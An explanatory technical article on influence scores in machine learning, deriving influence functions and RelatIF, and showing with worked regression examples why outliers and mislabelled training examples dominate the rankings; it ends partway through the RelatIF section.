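# Why outliers and mislabelled examples dominate influence scores, and how well RelatIF and similar corrections work

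## What is an influence score, and what is it used for?

An influence score estimates how much one training example contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Researchers use these scores to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. They sort the training set by score for a given prediction and read the examples at the top. Those examples are often outliers or mislabelled, and the same few can rank highest for many unrelated predictions. Several corrections, including RelatIF (2020), are meant to fix this.

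A training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the label the model should give it, such as "dog". For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word. The model turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as a vector $\theta$. The loss measures how far the output is from the label, and training uses gradients to search for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples small. The gradient of an example's loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on that example. Below, $g_i$ is the loss gradient for training example $i$ and $g_{test}$ is the loss gradient for the test example under study, both computed at the trained parameters.

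### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to learn how a training example affected the model is to retrain without it and measure the loss on the test example. If the loss goes up, the training example had been helping. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace this leave-one-out measure to statistical diagnostics for linear regression and note that it works for any kind of model.

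Scoring a whole training set by retraining takes $n+1$ training runs, which is impractical even for the largest companies when a single run requires a lot of computation. Randomness in training is a second problem, and more computing power only partly solves it. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and one retraining cannot separate the effect of the missing example from chance. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many training runs for each example.

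### The influence function, step by step

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a shortcut from robust statistics into modern machine learning. The method gives example $i$ slightly more weight than the others, rather than removing it, and calculates analytically how the best parameters would change.

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now add the loss of example $i$ once more, with a small weight $\epsilon$. The minimum shifts to $\hat\theta + \Delta$, and at the new minimum the gradient of the new objective must vanish:

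$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

Since $\epsilon$ is small, so is $\Delta$, and a first-order expansion will do. The first term becomes $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second term becomes $\epsilon g_i$, plus a remainder in $\epsilon\Delta$ that is small enough to drop. What is left is $H\Delta + \epsilon g_i \approx 0$, or

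$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon \, H^{-1} g_i$$

To see what this shift does to the test example, project it on the test gradient. The test loss changes by $g_{test}^T \Delta$, that is, by $-\epsilon \, g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$. The influence function is the resulting fall in test loss per unit of added weight:

$$I(i, test) = g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$$

Removing the example altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by $I(i,test)/n$.

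A positive score here means that the example helped. Koh and Liang, however, keep the minus sign in their formula, so a positive value marks a harmful example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow them in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the number it predicts for every input, and that number is the average of 100 training measurements, 50. If the loss is half the squared error, then $H = 1$ and each gradient is the prediction minus the measured value. The gradient is −5 for a test value of 55 and −10 for a training value of 60, so the score is their product, 50. The formula divides this by the 100 training measurements and predicts that deleting the 60 will raise the test loss by 0.50. Recomputing the average without the 60 gives a rise of 0.51.

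With many parameters, $H^{-1}$ scales the gradient by a different amount in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points. One more example hardly moves the parameters in directions where the training loss curves steeply, but the same size of gradient produces a large shift where the loss is nearly flat.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and their training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so $H$ may have zero or negative eigenvalues, which leave the inverse undefined or meaningless. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry and inverts $H + \lambda I$ instead. Damping slightly changes what the score measures, because it amounts to a penalty on moving away from the current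 parameters. Many implementations also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which cannot have negative eigenvalues for common losses such as cross-entropy, where it equals the Fisher information matrix. The term "curvature matrix" covers all of these.

The remaining problem is that inverting the Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, which is too many for large models. Koh and Liang avoid the inversion by approximating the vector $H^{-1}g_{test}$ iteratively, once per test example, and then taking its dot product with every training gradient. A later method, EK-FAC, which Zhu and Cangelosi explain in detail, approximates each layer's curvature by a product of two much smaller matrices.

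### Cheaper scores, and self-influence

The gradient dot product, $g_{test}^T g_i$, leaves out the curvature matrix. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) spells out its separate derivation. If the model takes one further training step on example $i$ alone, with step size $\eta$, its parameters move by $-\eta g_i$, and to first order the test loss falls by $\eta \, g_{test}^T g_i$. The dot product therefore describes a model that takes a single step, whereas the influence function describes one that settles into a new minimum after the change.

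TracIn (2020) sums this dot product over several checkpoints, which must be saved during training. It does not require the loss to be convex or training to have converged, and it captures effects from early in training that the final parameters no longer reflect.

Koh and Liang showed what the simplification loses in a small experiment with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on handwritten 1s and 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. With it, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. Li and colleagues found a starker gap with a similar model trained on pictures of clothing, where the ranking by inverse-Hessian response was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the exact effect of one training step. Neither ranking was a poor approximation of its own target.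 Two influence scores can disagree because they measure different things, which makes it harder to judge which is better.

When the test example is the training example itself, the score becomes self-influence:

$$I(i,i) = g_i^T H^{-1} g_i$$

The self-influence of example $i$, divided by $n$, estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it had not been trained on it. Self-influence cannot be negative if the curvature matrix is positive definite. Some researchers use it to measure memorisation, reasoning that a model has memorised an example if it gets the example right only because it was in the training data.

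### Do the scores match retraining in neural networks?

For simple convex models, the predicted changes match the actual ones. Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression on images of the ten digits. They also reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network that had not converged. However, that network had only 2,616 parameters, and the test covered the 100 examples with the highest predicted influence and continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

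Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found a much poorer match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, and explained the gap by splitting it into five parts. Three of them account for most of it. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained parameters. Damping keeps the model close to those parameters. Training had also not converged, so part of what retraining changes is the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are approximation errors, from treating the response as linear and from solving for $H^{-1}g$ only roughly, and they were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

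The influence formula approximates what Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To define it, they replace the training labels with the trained model's own predictions, which makes the current parameters optimal by construction. They then raise the loss on example $i$ while penalising changes in the predictions on the training data and movement of the parameters. The PBRF is the resulting model, which has partly unlearned example $i$ and otherwise stayed as it was.

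To compare the targets they deleted random training examples one at a time, 20 for each network, and correlated the predicted change in test loss with the change under each procedure. The Pearson correlations on handwritten digits were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
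| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are few, and the mixed signs in the first two columns probably show only that there is no reliable relation. The rank correlation corresponding to the −0.55 was 0.01. The last column is harder to attribute to chance, though some of its rank correlations are lower, such as 0.52 for LeNet. The authors conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. That seems fair for ranking examples, but it doesn't justify telling a user that the model would have answered differently had it never seen a certain document.

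Later work argues that part of the problem is the quantity being estimated. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, because the same data can yield different models, attribution should measure how an example changes the distribution of outcomes over training runs. They derive influence functions from this definition without assuming convexity. The estimates also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the data is enough to make scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a related gradient method) inconsistent. Averaging over several trained models can help, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends it mainly to address the mismatch between starting training from scratch and starting from trained parameters.

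The most recent assessment tests relevance instead of agreement with single deletions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then again without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as reflexive pronouns or a fact about two named entities. For test sentences that only the full model got right, they checked whether the high-scoring training sentences were the ones they had removed. They first scaled all gradients to unit length to stop a few very long ones from dominating, so their results are not evidence for the raw score.

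On average the scores favoured the right sentences, but many of the top ten lacked the target construction or fact. When examples were ranked by how much more they supported the correct sentence than a minimally different wrong one, up to 86% of the top ten contained the target construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives and 35% for facts. Many of the others were still related to the target. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can plausibly support "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The facts themselves may be part of the reason, since removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy by less than four points. The score without curvature was consistently the weakest of the three tested.

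BM25, an ordinary text search that counts shared words, found the reflexives perfectly and matched or trailed the best influence score elsewhere. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that other benchmarks conflict on whether gradient methods beat such a search.

### Explaining predictions and finding faulty data

Koh and Liang proposed influence functions for several purposes, and two of them have shaped the argument over outliers. The first is explaining a model's predictions. They took a photograph of a fish that two classifiers both labelled correctly and found the most helpful training images for each. For one classifier, these images superficially resembled the photograph, pixel by pixel. For the other, a neural network, they showed the distinctive markings of clownfish, and some of the helpful images were of dogs. Someone who asks why the model said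 "fish" wants training examples that bear on this particular photograph.

The other purpose of influence scores is to find faulty data, without starting from a particular prediction. Koh and Liang ranked the emails in a spam dataset by self-influence and checked them from the top for wrong labels. Such a search should find examples that distort the model everywhere.

A mislabelled photograph can therefore be a useful result in one list and an unhelpful one in the other. Deleting it might well change hundreds of predictions besides the one the user asked about, so it tells the user very little about that one. But an unusual example is sometimes the right explanation. In another of Koh and Liang's cases, a model that predicted hospital readmission made wrong predictions for many children because only four of its roughly 20,000 training patients were children, and three of those four had been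 readmitted. For one of the children it got wrong, those four patients were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.

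## Why do outliers and mislabelled examples get the highest scores?

An influence score multiplies the gradient of a test example by the gradient of a training example, so it grows with the length of either. Outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, which give them large positive or negative scores for most test examples, including many that are barely related to them.

### Two lengths and a cosine

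The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For the gradient dot product this gives

$$g_{test}^T g_i = \|g_{test}\| \, \|g_i\| \, \cos(g_{test}, \, g_i)$$

The influence function has the same structure, with a different vector for the training example:

$$g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i = \|g_{test}\| \, \|H^{-1} g_i\| \, \cos(g_{test}, \, H^{-1} g_i)$$

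Apart from its sign and the small weight $\epsilon$, $H^{-1}g_i$ is the parameter change from giving example $i$ extra weight. For a given test example, $\|g_{test}\|$ is the same in every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length $\|H^{-1}g_i\|$ depends on the training example but not the test example, so a training example that moves the parameters a long way has the same advantage in every ranking. Only the cosine measures whether the training example is relevant to this particular prediction.

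The cosine is at most 1 in size, and in models with many parameters it is usually much smaller. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.001 for a million parameters. This is only a baseline, because real gradients are not random and many share directions. Still, an example that moves the parameters 99 times as far as another gets the same score with only 1/99 of the cosine.

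Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) describe the same effect geometrically in *RelatIF*. The score projects the parameter change onto the test gradient, and a very large change has a large projection in most directions. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that separates two classes of points in a plane. A single outlier is the most influential training example for every test input in one region, and in the rest of the plane the most influential example is always one of five other high-loss examples. On two image datasets, they found a similar overlap between the most influential examples for different test inputs.

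A score with a large magnitude can be strongly negative. A harmful outlier therefore comes last in a list sorted from most helpful to most harmful, but first in a list sorted by absolute value.

### Why a wrong label lengthens the gradient

The last layer of a classifier shows where the length comes from. This layer takes a vector of features $\phi$, which the earlier layers have computed from the input, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. A further step turns the result into a vector $p$ of class probabilities. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

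$$\nabla_W L = (p - y)\,\phi^T$$

and its length is $\|p-y\| \, \|\phi\|$, the length of the error times the length of the features. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, a method for condensing text datasets, use this identity to compute gradient lengths for a whole corpus without a separate backward pass through the network for each text.

Suppose a two-class model assigns an example to the first class with probability 0.99. If the label agrees, the error is $(-0.01, \, 0.01)$, with length 0.014. If the label is wrong, the error is $(0.99, \, -0.99)$, with length 1.40. The input and features are the same in both cases, so the mislabelled copy's gradient is 99 times as long. In the last layer, it also points in exactly the opposite direction. Before the curvature matrix is applied, every score of the mislabelled copy is therefore −99 times that of the correct one.

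In a classifier, the length of the error cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so a flipped label stands out mainly because the model fits ordinary examples so well that their gradients almost vanish. If the probability the model assigns to an example's correct label rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the ratio of a mislabelled copy's gradient length to the original's rises from 99 to 999, although the copy's gradient has hardly changed. High loss and long gradients therefore tend to go together, which is why Barshan and colleagues describe the top-ranked examples as high-loss.

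### Residual and leverage

In linear regression the two factors of the gradient have established names. Suppose the model predicts $\theta^T x_i$, where $x_i$ contains the inputs and a constant 1 for the intercept. The residual is $r_i = y_i - \theta^T x_i$. With half the squared residual as the loss, the gradient is $-r_i x_i$ and the influence function becomes

$$I(i, test) = r_{test} \, r_i \; x_{test}^T H^{-1} x_i$$

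Leverage describes how far $x_i$ lies from the rest of the data, with distance measured by the curvature matrix:

$$h_i = \tfrac{1}{n} \, x_i^T H^{-1} x_i$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1. Self-influence is then $n \, r_i^2 \, h_i$, so a large residual, high leverage or both can make it high. A photograph of a typical dog labelled "cat" has a large residual and ordinary leverage. A correctly labelled photograph of a very unusual dog has high leverage, and its residual may be large or small depending on how well the model fits it.

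Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied influence functions to neural networks. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Least squares is not robust. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that one bad observation can shift the fitted line arbitrarily far. In their example, the data lie on the line $y = 2x$, and adding a single point at $(5, \, 1.2)$ makes the fit poor for every training value.

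According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, several early methods looked for a faulty observation by picking the point with the largest residual, which is correct if the faulty observation is normally distributed with a shifted mean. Cook and Weisberg proved in 1982 that this choice can be wrong under other assumptions, for example if the faulty observation has a larger variance instead. Residuals are also hard to compare because a point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself and so reduces its own residual.

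Robust regression deals with outliers by changing the fit. For instance, minimising the median of the squared residuals instead of their mean gives a line that can withstand errors in up to half the data. Corrections to influence scores leave the model unchanged and only re-rank its training examples.

### Seven points and one error

A small regression shows how residual and leverage combine. The inputs are the integers from −3 to 3, and each output equals its input, except at $x = 0$, where the output is mislabelled as 7. The model is $y = a + bx$, and the loss is half the squared residual.

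The outputs average 1, and the faulty point does not affect the slope because it is exactly in the middle. The fitted line is therefore $y = 1 + x$, one unit too high everywhere. The faulty point has a residual of 6 and every other point has a residual of −1. The curvature matrix $H$ is the average of $x_i x_i^T$. Its off-diagonal entries are zero because the inputs are symmetric around zero, and its diagonal entries are 1 and the mean squared input, 28/7 = 4, so $H = \text{diag}(1, 4)$.

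For the test point $(3, 3)$ the model predicts 4, so the test residual is −1 and the test gradient is $(1, 3)$. A correct training point has the gradient $(1, x_i)$, so its score is $1 + 3x_i/4$. The faulty point has the gradient $(-6, 0)$, so its score is −6.

| $x$ | $y$ | Residual | Leverage | Influence score on (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −1 | 0.46 | −1.25 |
| −2 | −2 | −1 | 0.29 | −0.50 |
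| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 0.14 | −6.00 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.29 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 0.46 | 3.25 |

The training point in the last row is identical to the test point, so no other example could be more relevant, yet the faulty point's score is almost twice as large in magnitude. In the factorisation, the vector $H^{-1}g_i$ has a length of 1.25 for the identical point and 6 for the faulty one, and the cosines are 0.82 and −0.32. The faulty point has the larger score because its parameter change is almost five times as long, even though its alignment is weaker.

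The same thing happens for other test points on the line $y = x$. At $(t, t)$ the test gradient is $(1, t)$, a correct training point scores $1 + t x_i/4$, and the faulty point scores −6. If $t$ lies between −3 and 3, no correct point scores above $1 + 9/4 = 3.25$, so the faulty point has the largest magnitude for every test point within the range of the data. A correct point at one end of the data has a larger magnitude only when $|t|$ exceeds about 6.7, because the slope then matters more than the intercept.

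The sign of each score depends on whether the test point lies above or below the fitted line. For a test point at $(3, 5)$, the line is one unit too low, so every score in the table changes sign and the faulty point becomes the most helpful example, with a score of 6. A faulty training example can therefore rank as the most helpful one because it pushes the prediction towards the test label.

Now suppose the same error of 7 occurs at $x = 3$, where the recorded value is 10 instead of 3. The line tilts towards the faulty point, so the point's residual is only 3.75, compared with 6 before. Its gradient is still about twice as long, 11.9 compared with 6, because the gradient multiplies the residual by the inputs. This error would look milder than the previous one if we compared only residuals, but it distorts both the intercept and the slope.

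### Is the dominance real?

Influence functions only approximate the effect of removing an example, so the outliers' high scores could come from approximation error. We can check this in least squares, where that effect has an exact formula.

The influence function estimates that removing example $i$ changes the parameters by $(nH)^{-1} g_i$. The matrix $nH$ still includes the contribution of example $i$ to the curvature, although the example is supposed to be gone. Taking that contribution out gives the exact change, and a standard identity for such updates, the Sherman–Morrison formula, simplifies it:

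$$(nH - x_i x_i^T)^{-1} g_i = \frac{1}{1 - h_i} \, (nH)^{-1} g_i$$

The true change is $1/(1-h_i)$ times the estimate. This factor is at least 1 and grows with leverage, so the influence function understates the effect of every removal, especially for high-leverage examples. For the faulty point at $x = 0$, the estimated change in the intercept is $-6/7 \approx -0.857$. Its leverage is 1/7, so the factor is 7/6 and the true change is −1, which restores the correct line. With the error at $x = 3$, the factor is 1.87, and the influence function estimates that removing the faulty point lowers the intercept by 0.54, when it actually lowers it by 1.

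Rescaling the scores in the table changes the faulty point's score from −6 to −7 and that of the correct training point at $x = 3$ from 3.25 to 6.07. The gap in magnitude narrows because the correct point has more leverage, but the faulty point's score is still larger. Removing the faulty point would actually move the prediction at $x = 3$ by 1, while removing the correct point would move it by 0.87.

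The factor is exact for parameters and predictions but not for the loss, which is curved, and the error matters with only seven points. Removing the faulty point lowers the loss on $(3, 3)$ from 0.5 to 0, whereas the influence function predicts a fall of 0.86. Removing the training point at $x = 3$ raises the same loss by 1.24, so the relevant example ranks first by actual change in loss. In a larger dataset, the faulty point ranks first again. If each of the six correct points occurs 100 times and the faulty one once, removing the faulty point changes the loss on $(3, 3)$ about 100 times as much as removing one copy of the training point at $x = 3$.

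At least in linear regression with enough data, outliers therefore score higher mostly because they do affect many predictions more than relevant examples do. If a user finds them unhelpful as explanations, a more accurate estimate of the effect of removing an example will not solve the problem.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins extend the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ to other models and to the removal of many examples at once. They start from the Newton step, which estimates the optimum after removal using the curvature of the remaining data. Daryl Pregibon observed in 1981 that this estimate is remarkably accurate for logistic regression. But each set of removed examples requires its own matrix inversion, and the effects of single examples don't add up to the effect of the set. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore compute the Newton step for each example separately and add the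 results. They call this the rescaled influence function.

For logistic regression the rescaling again comes down to $1/(1-h_i)$, now with

$$h_i = p_i (1-p_i) \; x_i^T (nH)^{-1} x_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability. The label does not appear in this formula. At a given prediction, then, a mislabelled example gets the same factor as its correctly labelled twin, and the large difference between their scores comes entirely from the residual.

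Without regularisation, the leverages usually add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The correction is negligible when examples far outnumber parameters and large when the two numbers are close. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both situations with logistic regression on features from images, text and audio. They removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training data, some random and some made up of similar examples, and compared the predicted changes with the changes after refitting.

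In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates matched the actual changes and ordinary influence functions underestimated them. On a set of dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features but only 1,800 images, ordinary influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation, which keeps leverage low. On photographs of cats and dogs, they also ranked some sets of examples in the wrong order, because the degree of underestimation depended on how the sets were chosen.

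In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image with the wrong label to the training set of a classifier that separates trucks from automobiles. They trained the model and estimated how removing that image would change the prediction for it. The ordinary influence function again tended to underestimate the effect, and the rescaled version came much closer. A search for mislabelled images using the ordinary score could therefore underrate the most damaging ones.

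Despite the similar name, this correction works in the opposite direction to RelatIF. It scales up the scores of high-leverage examples, whereas RelatIF divides each score by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. Rescaled influence functions predict the effect of removing examples, while RelatIF selects examples as explanations. The evidence for rescaling is limited to logistic regression. Its estimates were less accurate on the audio data and on the smallest samples of film reviews, and the method still needs the inverse of the curvature matrix.

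### Networks that memorise wrong labels

So far the model has been too simple to fit its faulty examples. A large neural network can fit them, which weakens the argument that they score highly because their gradients are long. Once the network predicts the wrong label with a probability of 0.99, the mislabelled example has an error length of 0.014, the same as a correctly labelled example that the network fits equally well.

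Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process in a small network trained on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately mislabelled. They describe a common pattern in which networks first learn what the examples of a class share and only later fit the wrong labels, so the errors on mislabelled examples start out large. In their own runs of 200 passes through the data, the predictions on the training images increasingly reflected the particular wrong labels. They did not measure gradients, but they did compare ways of detecting the mislabelled images. A score based on the length of $p - y$ early in training did far better than the measure they were studying, raising the probability of ranking a mislabelled image above a clean one by 0.32 on average.

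An example can have a large effect on a model and still have a small residual at the end of training. In least squares, an example's residual is $1 - h_i$ times what it would be if the model had never seen the example, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. Suppose that a label is wrong by 7 and the leverage is 0.99. The fitted model's prediction is only 0.07 away from the wrong label, and the influence function estimates 1% of the true effect of removing the example. Memorisation in a neural network is not the same as high leverage in a regression, but the comparison suggests that influence functions may miss an example's effect because the network has memorised it.

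An experiment by Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, supports this. They trained image classifiers on different subsets of data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. For each mislabelled image, they compared the predictions of models that had seen it with those of models that had not. The differences were consistently large in networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales internal signals by their mean and spread over the current batch. Training on a mislabelled image therefore strongly affected the prediction for that image, even though these networks brought the loss on wrong labels close to zero.

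Scores that use several checkpoints, such as TracIn, avoid part of this problem. Vo and colleagues also favour averaging over training, but they treat the final gradients inconsistently. They first assume that mislabelled examples have much longer final gradients than clean ones, and prove that the mislabelled examples then have higher self-influence. The proof also requires the ratio of gradient lengths to exceed the square root of the condition number of $H$ (the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature). They call this a mild condition, but if the condition number is 10,000, the gradient ratio must exceed 100, and in the two-class example it is 99.

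To justify averaging over checkpoints, Vo and colleagues assume instead that the network has memorised the noisy examples by the end of training, so their gradients are shorter than those of clean examples. The two assumptions cannot both hold at the same checkpoint, and Vo and colleagues did not measure which one does. They tested how well a text classifier performs after training on a small condensed dataset, for which they gave more weight to examples with short gradients. On news articles, accuracy was 80.9% without any weights, 78.3% with weights from the last checkpoint and 86.5% with weights from the whole of training, in which early checkpoints counted most. Gradient lengths from the end of training were evidently a poor basis for the weights, but accuracy alone does not show whether noisy examples had longer or shorter gradients.

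Doan and colleagues flipped 1% or 5% of the labels in four image datasets, trained convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation, and then measured the length (norm) of each training example's gradient. With batch normalisation, the mislabelled examples had clearly longer gradients than the clean ones on all four datasets. Without it, their gradients were shorter and harder to tell apart from those of clean examples. The results are plotted distributions from the end of training, so they show the direction of the difference but not its average size or how it changed during training.

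Residuals alone do not explain this result. In the main experiments of the same paper, networks with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels, which should have left them with smaller errors and shorter gradients. Doan and colleagues attribute the difference to the batch normalisation layer itself. In their analysis, the layer multiplies the gradient passing back through it by a learned scale divided by the spread of the batch. This ratio was well above 1 in every normalised layer of a small network they examined, so the same error can produce a longer gradient. When they compared networks at equal loss, averaging over all of training, atypical examples again had longer gradients with batch normalisation.

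Memorisation therefore weakens the dominance of mislabelled examples in influence scores, but doesn't necessarily end it. In a network with batch normalisation, a gradient dot product from the final checkpoint probably still ranks many wrong labels high. Without batch normalisation, the same score may miss them, and earlier checkpoints become more important. The influence function is harder to predict, because $H^{-1}$ can lengthen a short gradient that points in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

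## How does RelatIF separate local from global influence?

The influence function gives every training example the same small extra weight, and with that weight an outlier changes the whole model more than other examples do. Barshan and colleagues instead let the weight vary and limited the change to the model to a small amount $\delta$. They then asked which training example could change the loss on a given test example most within that limit.

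RelatIF divides an example's influence score, which measures its local influence on one prediction, by a measure of its global influence on the model. Barshan and colleagues measured global influence by the distance the parameters move in one version, theta-RelatIF, and by the change in the model's losses in the other, ell-RelatIF.

### Limiting the change in the parameters

With an extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $i$, the parameters move by $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_i$ and the test loss changes by $-\epsilon \, I(i, test)$. Theta-RelatIF limits the length of the move:

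$$|\epsilon| \, \|H^{-1} g_i\| \le \delta$$

The change in test loss is proportional to $\epsilon$, so it is largest at the largest permitted weight, $|\epsilon| = \delta / \|H^{-1} g_i\|$. At that weight, its size is

$$\delta \, \frac{|I(i, test)|}{\|H^{-1} g_i\|}$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, and with the sign restored to distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, the score is

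$$\text{theta-RelatIF}(i, test) = \frac{I(i, test)}{\|H^{-1} g_i\|}$$

The derivation treats both linear approximations as exact, so it describes small changes to the model.

In the seven-point regression with one faulty label, $\|H^{-1} g_i\|$ is 6 for the faulty point and 1.25 for the correct point at $x = 3$. If the parameters may move by at most 0.1, the faulty point's weight can increase by at most 0.017 and the correct point's by 0.08. At these weights, the faulty point changes the loss on the test point $(3, 3)$ by 0.10 and the correct point by 0.26. This reverses the order at equal weights, where the faulty point had almost twice the effect.

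An example that the model fits almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, so RelatIF's limit permits it a very large weight. It can then rank first for a test example even though deleting it would change almost nothing. RelatIF can still be checked by retraining. Barshan and colleagues delete an example, retrain the model, and compare the score with the change in test loss divided by the change in the model as a whole.

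### Limiting the change in the losses

Ell-RelatIF applies to models that output probabilities, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. (Cross-entropy is the usual case.) It limits how much the losses change on data drawn from the model itself. Take an input $x$ from the training set, draw a label $y$ from the model's own predicted probabilities, and write $g(z)$ for the loss gradient on this example $z = (x, y)$. The limit is

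$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\text{change in loss on } z\right)^2\right] \le \delta^2$$

The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of these gradients, $F = \mathbb{E}[g(z) g(z)^T]$. Barshan and colleagues use it as the curvature matrix here, so an extra weight on example $i$ changes the loss on $z$ by $-\epsilon \, g(z)^T F^{-1} g_i$. Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$\epsilon^2 \, g_i^T F^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[g(z) g(z)^T] \, F^{-1} g_i = \epsilon^2 \, g_i^T F^{-1} F F^{-1} g_i = \epsilon^2 \, g_i^T F^{-1} g_i$$

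The expectation is the Fisher matrix itself, so it cancels one of the two inverses. What remains is $\epsilon^2$ times the self-influence $I(i,i)$. The largest permitted weight is therefore $\delta / \sqrt{I(i,i)}$, and the same substitution as before gives

$$\text{ell-RelatIF}(i, test) = \frac{I(i, test)}{\sqrt{I(i,i)}}$$

The limit amounts to one on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the reweighted model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. If the parameters move by a small $\Delta$, the average divergence over the training inputs is approximately

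$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, \Delta^T F \Delta$$

The divergence has no first-order term because the probabilities still sum to 1 after the move, which makes the average gradient of the log-probability zero. The second-order term contains the average curvature of the loss under the model's own predictions, which equals $F$. Substituting $\Delta = -\epsilon F^{-1} g_i$ into this term gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \epsilon^2 I(i,i)$. To second order, then, limiting the average squared change in loss to $\delta^2$ is the same as limiting the divergence to $\delta^2/2$.

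The cancellation requires the influence function and the limit to use the same matrix. Barshan and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix and the Hessian approximately agree when the model's probabilities match the real label distribution, and they found that both return similar examples in practice. Damping breaks the cancellation because, with $F + \lambda I$ in place of $F$ in the inverses, the true average squared change is $\epsilon^2 \, g_i^T (F + \lambda I)^{-1} F (F + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i$, which is smaller than $\epsilon^2$ times the damped self-influence. The gap is widest for gradients in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so ell-RelatIF with damping penalises examples with such gradients more than their effect on the losses justifies.

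### From projection to cosine

The influence score projects the parameter change onto the test gradient. Theta-RelatIF divides by the length of the change and leaves

$$\frac{I(i, test)}{\|H^{-1} g_i\|} = \|g_{test}\| \, \cos(g_{test}, \, H^{-1} g_i)$$

Only the angle now affects the ranking. This is the ordinary cosine, based on the ordinary inner product $a^T b$.

Ell-RelatIF is also a cosine, but with the inner product $\langle a, b \rangle = a^T F^{-1} b$. Under it, a vector $a$ has length $\sqrt{a^T F^{-1} a}$, so the length of $g_i$ is $\sqrt{I(i,i)}$, and the inner product of $g_{test}$ and $g_i$ is the influence score. Multiplying both gradients by $F^{-1/2}$ and taking the ordinary cosine gives the same result. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, write RelatIF in this form, but they use the Hessian in place of $F$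 and also divide by the square root of the test example's self-influence, which doesn't change the ranking.

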